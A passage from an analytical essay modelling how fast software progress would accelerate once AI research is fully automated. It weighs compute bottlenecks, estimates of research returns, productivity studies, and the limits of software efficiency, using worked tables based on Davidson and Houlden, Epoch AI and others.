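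As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the simple model. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. If labour then grows without bound while C stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero and leaves:

maximum speed = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies this formula to an objection from Epoch AI, which cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The maximum speed would then be 2^2.5, or about 6 times the baseline, no matter how many automated researchers a company had or how clever they were. Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates of ρ, which puts the maximum between about 2 and 100 times the baseline.

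A cap also makes the burst fade faster. Near the maximum speed, the extra labour that better software provides no longer raises the pace. The pace therefore falls in proportion to S^(−β), as it would if labour stayed constant, and the total gain is:

total gain = f^(1/β)

With a β of 0.5, as in the example, and an f of 5.7 (the exact maximum at ρ = −0.4), software improves 32-fold, or 1.5 OOMs, in about 7 months. Without a cap, the same initial speedup would give 3.8 OOMs. The 1.5 OOMs of software improvement correspond to only about 0.75 OOMs of training efficiency. This fits Epoch's claim that such a bottleneck would end the process within one OOM of efficiency improvement, although Davidson could not tell how Epoch reached that figure.

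The following table applies the formula to 30 copies at 30 times human speed. After allowing for duplicated work, they provide 231 times as much labour as before (30 × 7.7). The last two columns are new calculations that assume β = 0.5 and labour that keeps growing as software improves.

| ρ | Maximum speed | Initial speedup | Total gain (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
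| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| 0 | none | 15 | 5.9 |

Even a mild bottleneck greatly reduces the total gain. At ρ = −0.2, the total gain is only 2.3 OOMs, compared with 4.5 in the example, because labour contributes less and less as it outgrows the supply of experiments. The gain is this much smaller even though the initial speedup is close to the 8 used in the example and the maximum speed of 32 seems high.

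### Is AI research limited in this way?

In his Forethought note, Davidson gives several reasons to expect a milder bottleneck in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic estimates are hard to get right, and they often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so applying them to increases of several orders of magnitude is a bold extrapolation. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because businesses eventually develop production methods that suit the inputs they have. Automated researchers might do so within days or weeks.

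The economic data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers think faster or better. In AI research, ability seems to matter a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how fast research would go at a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher, compared with one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was about 6 times as fast.

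Davidson also replies that software improvements reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A sceptic might respond that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which use more computing power as models grow. Davidson points out that companies can run far fewer of these large experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed down. But even if he is right, the savings come only after software has improved, so they could make the burst fade more slowly but do not raise its starting pace.

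The value of f therefore depends partly on how far small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about this. They noted that small experiments are already standard and that faster coding would allow many more, but one pointed out that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training with human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2. Some research, such as writing better scaffolding or fine-tuning models for special purposes, needs little computing power. Davidson argues that a company could concentrate on whichever approaches are least limited by computing power.

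He also finds the maximum speeds implied by most economic estimates implausibly low. He thinks that trillions of superintelligent researchers would surely speed up progress more than 10-fold, which rules out values of ρ below about −0.3, and probably more than 30-fold, which rules out values below −0.2. These are judgements about how much labour could achieve with today's chips, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. They may well be right, but they assume that a large speedup is possible, so they aren't independent evidence for a high f.

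Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which gives an initial speedup of 7.5 to 15 for 30 copies at 30 times human speed. The example's 8-fold speedup is near the bottom of that range. Davidson thinks the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown by about five OOMs. That may be reasonable for an explosion, but it is too optimistic for a temporary speedup, where using −0.2 instead of 0 halves f and removes more than half of the OOMs in the table. The example keeps the simple model, so its total gain of 4.5 OOMs assumes no such bottleneck.

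### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck directly. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They infer how easily companies can replace labour with computing power from how the companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company will use σ percent more computing power per employee, where σ is the elasticity of substitution and equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

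The result depends on what counts as an input. When Whitfill and Wu use raw computing power, they find a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of spending on staff fell, which suggests that computing power and labour are substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu instead count experiments close in size to the largest training runs, they find a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages because the largest models kept growing, yet the share of spending on staff still fell. This suggests that experiments and labour are almost perfect complements.

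With equal weights and a σ of 2.58, 30 copies at 30 times human speed would produce an initial speedup of about 80 times. If σ were zero, there would be no speedup, because additional researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also makes their measure of research computing power a fixed fraction of training computing power, which the second regression controls for. That regression therefore mostly captures how headcount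 changes with prices. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

The first estimate is based on better data, but it changes with the method. It falls to 1.49 if Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of computing power differently. A σ of 0.89 is below 1 and corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and an initial speedup of about 10, though they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar. They also point out that controlling for training compute should not have changed the first estimate if its model were correct. Because they treat all labour as alike, their data can't show what happens when researchers think faster.

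### Could full automation bring no speedup?

All of these estimates assume that fast-thinking AI systems also learn fast. Vladimir Nesov questioned this in a comment on Greenblatt's case for a large speedup without an explosion. Current AI systems acquire what he calls deep skills mainly when their developers train a new version. Between releases, a system may reason perhaps 200 times as fast as a person, but only with the skills it already has. Some research requires many deep skills, each building on the last. AI systems could do all of this research no faster than people, because each new skill would have to wait for a new model. Nesov therefore thinks it somewhat likely that full automation would bring no speedup if companies achieve it by scaling up current methods.

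Greenblatt replied that Nesov was describing systems that automate perhaps 98% of AI research, since they could do almost everything within the current approach but could not find new approaches. He also argued that systems able to do all the work within the current approach would have to be at least reasonably good at making significant advances, which they could then use to overcome their own limitations. Nesov answered that he did mean full automation, but by systems that learn slowly.

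The definition of full automation allows for Nesov's case because it specifies what the systems can do, not how fast. Davidson and Houlden's more specific case assumes AI researchers that are as capable as people and think 30 times as fast, which would hardly describe systems that learned new skills much more slowly than people. If thinking speed contributed nothing, the simple model would give only the 2.8-fold speedup from the copies. If slow learning also held back the copies, even that speedup could disappear. Nesov's objection is therefore a good reason to take the lower end of the range from 2 to 32 seriously, and perhaps to allow for values below 2.

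### One company's share of the research

A company also benefits from research by competitors, universities and independent developers. If only one company automates its research, the speedup applies only to its own share of this work. Suppose it produces 30% of the software progress it benefits from. An 8-fold speedup of that share raises its overall pace to 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 = 3.1 times the baseline. If it produces 80%, its overall pace rises to 6.6 times the baseline.

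The difference would be smaller if the leading companies automated their research at about the same time, because each would also get ideas from the others faster. It would matter more for a company that is far behind and obtains a copy of an automated researcher, for example by stealing it. Such a company probably relies heavily on other people's research, which its new workforce would not speed up.

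## Choosing a value for the returns to research effort

Researchers can estimate r, the other main input to the calculation, before anyone automates AI research, because they can already at least partly observe how fast software and research effort are growing. If both grow steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The available estimates fall on both sides of 1. The temporary speedup case assumes r is below 1, and there 0.6 is a reasonable central value, though 0.5 and 0.8 are about as easy to defend.

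### Estimates from existing software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) developed methods for estimating r and applied them to several kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the data behind the estimates.

| Field | What counts as progress | What counts as research input | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
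| Computer chess | Less computing time for the same playing strength | Tests of proposed changes to the program | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | More efficient solvers | Authors publishing in the field | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Less computing power to train a model to the same accuracy | Authors publishing in the field | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Less training data for the same performance | Authors publishing in the field | 1.6 |
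| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | More efficient solvers | Authors publishing in the field | 3.5 |

The chess estimate is based on the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent savings in computing time. The standard error is 0.15, so values slightly above 1 are possible. For the other four fields, Epoch had only an average rate of progress over several years, effectively a single data point. The computer vision estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

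Epoch gives the most weight to chess because of its data. Eth and Davidson prefer computer vision because it is closer to the research behind today's leading AI systems. Both reasons are sensible, but choosing computer vision over chess raises the starting point from 0.8 to 1.4. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 for software in general but allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the underlying parameter.

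Estimates for other kinds of technology don't narrow the range. Epoch's estimate for the US economy as a whole is about 0.25, while Eth and Davidson cite about 5 for AI chips, though they think that may be somewhat too high.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate and adjust it five times to fit fully automated AI research.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
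|---|---|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and productivity studies, weighed by judgement |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured rates of progress in image recognition |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | A measured rate of progress and a guess about the limits of software |

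The first adjustment converts training efficiency into parallel-researcher equivalents, the unit used in the example. The second adds gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which the vision estimate leaves out. Davidson and Houlden think these gains could matter a lot because they can make AI systems think faster, but suspect they run out quickly unless the underlying model improves.

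The third adjustment is necessary because computer vision researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress that the estimate attributes to extra researchers therefore came from extra experiments. The equation of motion shows how large the correction should be. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and both grow steadily, then:

measured ratio = r × (1 + growth rate of experiment compute / growth rate of labour)

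If experiment compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, it would be correct to halve r. Davidson and Houlden cut r by a quarter, which implies that experiment compute grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. They justify the smaller cut by arguing that companies can't run more of the most important experiments than before, because those experiments grow along with the biggest training runs. Whitfill and Wu found conflicting results on whether computing power can replace labour, so the size of this adjustment remains uncertain.

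The fourth adjustment concerns the size of experiments, not their number. Each new generation of hardware let researchers try methods that nobody had been able to test at that scale, and some of these were probably easy improvements. Fixed hardware removes that source of progress. To estimate this effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of training efficiency in image recognition. Epoch found a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI, which looked only at the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found 16 months. The studies also differ in method and in the years they cover, so hardware may not explain the whole gap.

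For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten OOMs from its effective limits and that r falls to zero in equal steps over that distance, so each OOM of progress lowers r by 0.17. They expect one OOM every two years, or about three by 2030.

### Which changes would push r below 1

The final value of 1.2 is close enough to the threshold that changing one judgement can push it below. If we halve r for fixed experiment compute instead of cutting it by a quarter, the result is 0.8. Leaving out the increase for post-training also gives about 0.8. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth only 1.7 doublings of parallel researchers, as the small machine-learning experiments suggest, the result is almost exactly 1. Applying the same adjustments to the chess estimate gives 0.7, although the conversion from training efficiency doesn't really suit chess, because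 Epoch measured running time there.

Changes that raise the estimate are just as easy to find. Using the 2.5 from studies of human productivity raises it to 1.5. If full automation came soon enough that returns had hardly worsened, r would be about 1.7.

The increase for better capabilities is the most speculative step, because it requires a judgement about how many extra copies a smarter system is worth. Davidson and Houlden therefore also estimate r for improvements that only make AI cheaper to run. They get a range of 1 to 2 and conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this calculation leaves out the three downward adjustments from the main chain, which together reduce r by about 70% and would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. So without the gains from better capabilities, their own adjustments suggest a temporary speedup rather than an explosion.

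### Problems with the data and the model

Research input is difficult to measure even when the researchers are human. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure, such as the number of people working on the best chess programs, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as everyone working on game-playing programs. Faster growth in measured input lowers the estimate of r, so a narrow measure makes the estimate too low if some of the field's ideas came from a larger, slower-growing community. Leaving out growing inputs, such as computing power for experiments, makes the estimate too high.

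A more basic problem is that the data often fail to show that the chosen measure of research input matters at all. Erdil and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, a model with research input should fit the data significantly better than one in which research has no effect. Often none of the available measures passes this test. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the assumptions built into them, though this doesn't mean that research has no effect.

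Measures of output have similar weaknesses. An average rate of progress can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in response to research. AI developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes software appear to improve faster than it does and r appear higher than it is.

Even a perfect measurement of r would come from conditions very different from full automation. Economists normally apply the equation of motion to research effort that grows by a few per cent a year. Erdil and colleagues say the equation is appropriate where exponential growth in research inputs should eventually produce exponential growth in the technology. In the example, labour jumps about a thousandfold at once and then grows another 32,768-fold in 19 months. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, although some experiments have to wait for the results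 of others. This probably makes the calculated burst too fast, and it could also make r too high once the automated workforce becomes very large.

### Innovations that pay off only at larger scale

A post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter gives another reason to expect a lower r. Some innovations save a larger share of computing power when a developer uses more of it. A company that adopts one of them and then keeps building larger models will seem to make rapid software progress for years, even if its researchers discover nothing new.

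The post's main evidence is an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. Most of this gain comes from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

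On a logarithmic scale, the same ideas produce less than a fifth as much gain at 10^15 operations as at 10^23. An estimate of r based on attributing the whole gain to researchers could therefore be several times too high for a period when computing power stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for the scale of hardware covers some of this effect, because OpenAI's fixed performance level excludes part of the benefit of larger models. The adjustment may be too small, since the effect could be much stronger in language models than in image recognition.

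None of the experiment's training runs used more than 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure requires extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The experiment also didn't test improvements in training data, which are at least as important as new algorithms according to Epoch AI's post. If better data help just as much at a fixed scale, r might fall only slightly.

The same post also gives a reason for a higher r. Earlier estimates for language models assumed that software progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold a year. The author's best guess is now about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The author expects this to raise r several-fold, but a tenfold yearly gain implies a growth rate only about 2.1 times that of a threefold gain, so r would roughly double if research input grew as previously assumed. Doubling Davidson and Houlden's 1.2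 would count some gains twice, because the tenfold figure includes post-training, which their calculation already adds separately.

The author finds the net effect unclear but leans towards thinking that an explosion is less likely than he or she previously believed.

### Newer estimates

Tadepalli estimates two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns measure how much more research AI systems can do with the same computing power on tasks they can already perform. Capability returns measure how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. He estimates efficiency returns at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1, which happens in 49% of his simulations.

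After full automation, no tasks are left to automate, so the efficiency figure is the relevant one for a temporary speedup. Its median is just above 1, but the model does not include computing power for experiments. Applying Davidson and Houlden's one-quarter reduction for fixed experiment compute would lower the median to 0.8.

Tadepalli also questions whether better capabilities can be converted into extra copies at all. Models that make this conversion imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the field's leading researchers, which he finds implausible. His objection applies to the step in Davidson and Houlden's chain that doubles r. However, his efficiency figure may miss some of the benefit of smarter researchers, because he takes it from studies of progress on a fixed set of tasks.

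Better data could narrow the range considerably. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues look instead at how much AI already helps researchers. They calculate that, for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude, the company's AI system, made them four times as productive. Even if this were true, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, it would imply an increase of only about 9% per point. This suggests that the feedback loop is currently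 below its threshold, but it is weak evidence about r after full automation, when human work no longer holds the AI systems back.

### The range below the threshold

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, three times lower and three times higher than their median of 1.2. As with f, they treat each doubling within the range as equally likely. The probability that r is below 1 is then:

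ln(1/0.4) / ln(3.6/0.4) ≈ 0.42

If r is below 1, its median is about 0.63, the geometric mean of 0.4 and 1, and it has a 50% chance of lying between 0.5 and 0.8. The example's value of 0.6 is therefore close to the median for a temporary speedup, though it is half of Davidson and Houlden's overall median.

These figures depend on the judgements behind the central estimate of 1.2. If we keep the width of the range but centre it on 0.8, as a larger deduction for fixed experiment compute would suggest, the chance of an r below 1 rises to 60% and the median of the values below 1 falls to 0.52. Using Tadepalli's unadjusted efficiency returns instead raises that median to about 0.76, if their distribution is roughly log-normal. We would therefore use 0.6 as the central value and repeat every calculation with 0.5 and 0.8.

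### How much the choice matters

The next table varies r in the main example and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

| r | Total gain (OOMs) | Gain in the first year (OOMs) | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| **0.6** | **4.5** | **3.7** | **12.2** |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| 0.8 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.8 |

Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the total gain from 4.5 to 12 OOMs (about 15 to 40 doublings), but increases the first-year gain only from about 12 to 19 doublings. The total is so sensitive to r because the total number of doublings is proportional to r/(1 − r). Raising r by 1% adds about 2.5% to that number at r = 0.6 and about 5% at r = 0.8.

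For a given f, first-year figures depend much less on r than totals do, because the burst starts at the same pace whatever r is and the difference takes time to build up. After three months, software has doubled 5.4 times if r is 0.6 and 6.7 times if r is 0.8.

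## Correcting for earlier automation and for the limits of software

Weaker AI systems will have been speeding up research for some time before it is fully automated, and software can't become more efficient forever. The calculation so far leaves out both facts. Plausible corrections for them shrink the burst in the example from fifteen doublings to about eight.

### Improvements made before full automation

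The example's 8-fold speedup compares fully automated research with research by people alone. But by the time AI systems can do all the work, earlier ones will have done most of it and found many of the easier improvements. In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden note that if full automation could speed up software progress 30-fold, earlier systems may already have sped it up 10-fold.

Greenblatt suggests lowering f so that it measures the speedup over the AI systems that existed eight months before full automation. If research with those systems was already twice as fast as research by people alone, f falls from 8 to 4. He calls this method ad hoc, but the equation of motion gives almost the same answer.

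Suppose AI's contribution to research grows at a steady rate for two years before full automation, while continued growth in staff and computing power sustains the baseline pace. AI's contribution is how many times faster research goes with its help than without it, starting from the same software. This help puts software ahead of where people alone would have taken it. With β = 0.5, each doubling of that lead makes further progress 29% slower for a given amount of research effort. The next table, a new calculation, shows how much of an 8-fold speedup remains.

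| AI's contribution just before full automation | Extra doublings already made | Initial speedup (f) | Total gain (OOMs) | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.5 | 12.2 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| **2.7 times** | **2.0** | **4.0** | **3.0** | **8.4** |
| 4 times | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 8 times | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

An f of 4 corresponds to AI systems that make research 2.7 times as fast just before full automation. Eight months earlier, they would have made it about 1.9 times as fast, and dividing 8 by 1.9 gives a little over 4. Greenblatt's rule works here because the benefit of an early boost wears off at a rate of β × g₀, or over roughly 8.7 months in this example. If software had been doubling every 6 months instead of every 3, the better comparison would be with the AI systems of about 17 months earlier.

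With f = 4, software improves about 1,000-fold (3.0 OOMs) in 16 months, instead of 32,768-fold in 19 months. That is five fewer doublings, even though AI made only two extra ones before full automation. This is because full automation adds the same amount of labour in both cases, but with f = 4 that labour starts on harder problems.

However, the original 8 may already include part of this correction, because Davidson and Houlden deliberately set it low for the same reason. If we start instead from the simple model's 15-fold speedup, a contribution of 2.7 leaves an f of 7.5. An f of 4 is therefore cautious, and 8 is still defensible.

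With his own parameters, Greenblatt's correction gives about 2.5 years of AI progress in the first year. If software normally accounts for half of AI progress, that is five years of software progress, or 20 doublings. With r = 0.6 and p = 0.3, this would require an f of about 27. In the slow-corporation argument (Greenblatt and Lifland), Greenblatt guessed only 20 for the whole jump from human researchers, so he probably used a higher r here, unless his p was much lower. At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, an f of just under 4 would be enough, ignoring the limits of software. So we shouldn't read his 2.5 years as an estimate for a burst that fades as quickly as the one in the example.

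### Why the gradual model gave more dramatic results

In a variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden simulate the approach to full automation directly. AI starts by making research 10% faster. Its contribution then grows linearly for five years, during which computing power increases 4,096-fold, and reaches a maximum between 2 and 32. The chance of ten years of AI progress within one year rises from 17% to 32% in this variant, although we might expect the earlier automation to make the burst smaller.

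The reason is that they also changed the inputs. In the main model, they reduce r by 0.5 to account for progress before full automation. The gradual version simulates that progress, so they leave out the deduction, which raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and lowers the probability that r starts below 1 from 42% to 26%. They also place the limits of software three orders of magnitude further away, because the simulation starts earlier. Davidson has since explained that with unchanged inputs, the gradual version would give slower progress than the main model.

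The gradual version doesn't fully restore the deduction either. As software improves, r declines, but only from 1.7 to about 1.3 after three OOMs, which is still above the 1.2 in the main model.

Greenblatt also thinks five years is unrealistically long and that the one-time jump therefore no longer shows up. The example supports this, since with r = 0.6, p = 0.3 and a maximum contribution of 8, the pace in the gradual variant never exceeds about 1.3 times the baseline and has fallen below it by the time AI reaches full automation. This result is too pessimistic, because the variant counts growing computing power only through AI's contribution to research. In the table above, growth in staff and computing power also offsets the rising difficulty, and even the last row, which has no jump, has an f of 1.7.

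Three OOMs may be too small an allowance for progress before full automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that, at current rates of progress, software would become three to eight OOMs more efficient by 2035 even without full automation. In Davidson and Houlden's gradual variant, where the limits are typically 14 OOMs away at the start, eight OOMs of progress would reduce an r of 1.7 to about 0.7. Full automation would then bring a temporary speedup, even though r started well above the threshold.

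### How much AI speeds up research now

The size of the correction depends on AI's contribution just before full automation, which nobody can measure yet. But studies of current AI systems give some idea of how far those systems are from the contribution of 2.7 that an f of 4 requires.

One of the most detailed studies covers ordinary software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 200,000 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose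 AI use had not changed to correct for other changes over time.

The company approached its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with experience. With the strictest controls for changes over time, the estimated gain was about 1.5-fold. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. The gains were mostly in newer code, with hardly any in the oldest code.

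He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. They treat the results as closer to an upper bound than to an average. Earlier studies found smaller and less consistent effects. In controlled experiments, developers completed isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, while experienced open-source developers in a field study were 19% slower with AI. A study of more than 16,000 Microsoft engineers found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. None of these figures measures AI research, and pull request counts are only a rough measure of productivity. Developers also chose when to start using AI, which makes the size of the effect uncertain.

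AI's share of the code is an even worse guide to the speed of research. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, yet output per developer had only doubled.

Doubling researchers' output would also less than double the pace of AI research, because experiments wouldn't run any faster. In the simple model from earlier, if researchers get twice as much done, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If they get 1.5 times as much done, it rises by a factor of about 1.2. For AI to make research 2.7 times as fast, researchers would have to get about seven times as much done.

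Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through the strength of the feedback loop. They multiply three quantities:

- How much algorithms improve in response to more research effort
- How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. Once AI does all the research, this product equals r in the example.

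They compare a 9% increase in research effort per capability point with the 15% needed for acceleration, which implies a product of about 0.6. This matches the example's r only by coincidence, because people still do part of the work today. If the productivity gain of Anthropic's engineers were twofold instead of the fourfold they reported, the product would be about 0.3. They think the loop has strengthened recently, so these values could soon be out of date.

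To improve the estimate, they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The last would be especially useful because it bears directly on how many of the easier improvements AI has already found.

AI's contribution could also stay fairly small until shortly before full automation. In the study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company increasingly relied on automated review. If people still had to do a third of the research work at their old speed, AI could make research at most three times as fast overall, even if it did the rest instantly. Automating that last third would then greatly increase the speed of research. The more such human bottlenecks persist, the closer f stays to its uncorrected value.

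### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first fully automated researchers will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below the effective limits of software, the point beyond which it can't become more efficient. They measure the distance in training efficiency and use human learning as an intermediate step (Forethought).

The human brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 operations, and that these systems then match a human expert while using the same amount of computing power. Human learning would therefore be four orders of magnitude more efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

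They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in people.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Training on much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Using better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Removing physical constraints on the brain, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
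| Extending the differences in ability between people | 3 to 10 times |
| Finding better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Coordinating better than people can through language | 3 to 10 times |

The estimate of the first gain comes from comparing the brain with language models. A common rule for training language models efficiently is to use about 20 pieces of data per adjustable parameter. The brain has about 10^14 connections, but at one piece of data per second it takes in only about 10^9 in thirty years. If the rule applied to brains, a learner with more data and fewer connections could perform as well with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. But the brain may learn so differently that the rule doesn't apply.

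Multiplying the gains gives about 4 orders of magnitude at the low end and 14 at the high end. Davidson and Houlden reduce the 14 to 10 because 14 seems extreme to them and some gains may overlap. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16.

Critics argue that this range is much too narrow. They ask why better learning algorithms should bring at most a 30-fold gain instead of a 300-fold or three-million-fold one, since no known law of physics rules out the larger numbers. Davidson agrees that this part of the estimate is especially poorly grounded. Several of its numbers are guesses he got from people with relevant expertise, and he accepts that a wider range would be reasonable. When he raised the upper bound by six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of AI progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years'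 worth rose by about ten percentage points.

Past progress doesn't establish how far software can improve. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching GPT-2's performance fell by two OOMs in three years and found no examples of much larger gains, so even six OOMs would be unprecedented. But this measures the cost of reproducing an old result, whereas the limits here concern how much better a model developers can train with a fixed amount of computing power. There may be much more room for the second kind of improvement. Larger gains have also occurred in another field, where transistors became about eight OOMs cheaper between 1969 and 2005.

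A single distance to the limits of software also doesn't show that some parts of an AI system may be closer to their limits than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If this code already achieves 50% of what the hardware allows, its efficiency can at most double. Progress that depends on such parts will stop long before software as a whole reaches its limits.

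### What the limits do to the burst

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so it is half its original value after half of those doublings.

Suppose the limit in the example is 40 doublings away. In the example's unit, parallel-researcher equivalents, this corresponds to six OOMs of training efficiency, the bottom of the range. Each doubling then lowers r by 0.6/40, or 0.015. The published procedure repeats three steps:

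1. Double the software and add the time this takes to the total.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), using the current value of r.
3. Subtract 0.015 from r.

With f = 8, the first doubling takes 11 days. The second takes 15% longer than the first, and the third takes 16% longer than the second. By the eleventh, the increase over the previous doubling is 27%. The pace returns to the baseline after about 11 doublings (3.3 orders of magnitude) and 11 months. With a constant r, the same procedure gives 15 doublings in 18 months.

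The burst ends 29 doublings short of the limit. By then r has fallen only from 0.6 to about 0.44, but each decrease makes the pace fade faster. More distant limits have a smaller effect. If the limit is 11 OOMs of training efficiency away (about 73 doublings in the example's unit), the burst brings about 12 doublings, and at 16 OOMs it brings 13. The disagreement about the upper end of the range therefore has little effect on the size of a burst that starts at r = 0.6.

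Limits matter much more when r is close to the threshold, as the next table shows for f = 8.

| r at full automation | Doublings with no limit | Doublings with a limit 40 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| **0.6** | **15** | **10.9** |
| 0.8 | 40 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | Unlimited | 22.5 |

Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 25 doublings without a limit on software, but only six with one. The limit therefore makes the total gain much less sensitive to errors in r and eliminates the very large totals near the threshold.

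These results depend on the assumption that r falls evenly, which Davidson and Houlden say could easily be wrong in either direction. If r stayed constant until software was within one OOM of its limits, a burst of 15 doublings would end long before the limit had any effect. But r could also drop much earlier, for example if the remaining improvements required experiments too large for the available chips.

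With both corrections (f = 4 and a limit 40 doublings away), the example gives 8 doublings (2.4 OOMs) in about 11 months. Software doubles 8.3 times in the first year, compared with just over 12 times in the original calculation. Most of the difference comes from the lower f, because the limit has little effect until the later doublings.

### Longer training runs as progress slows

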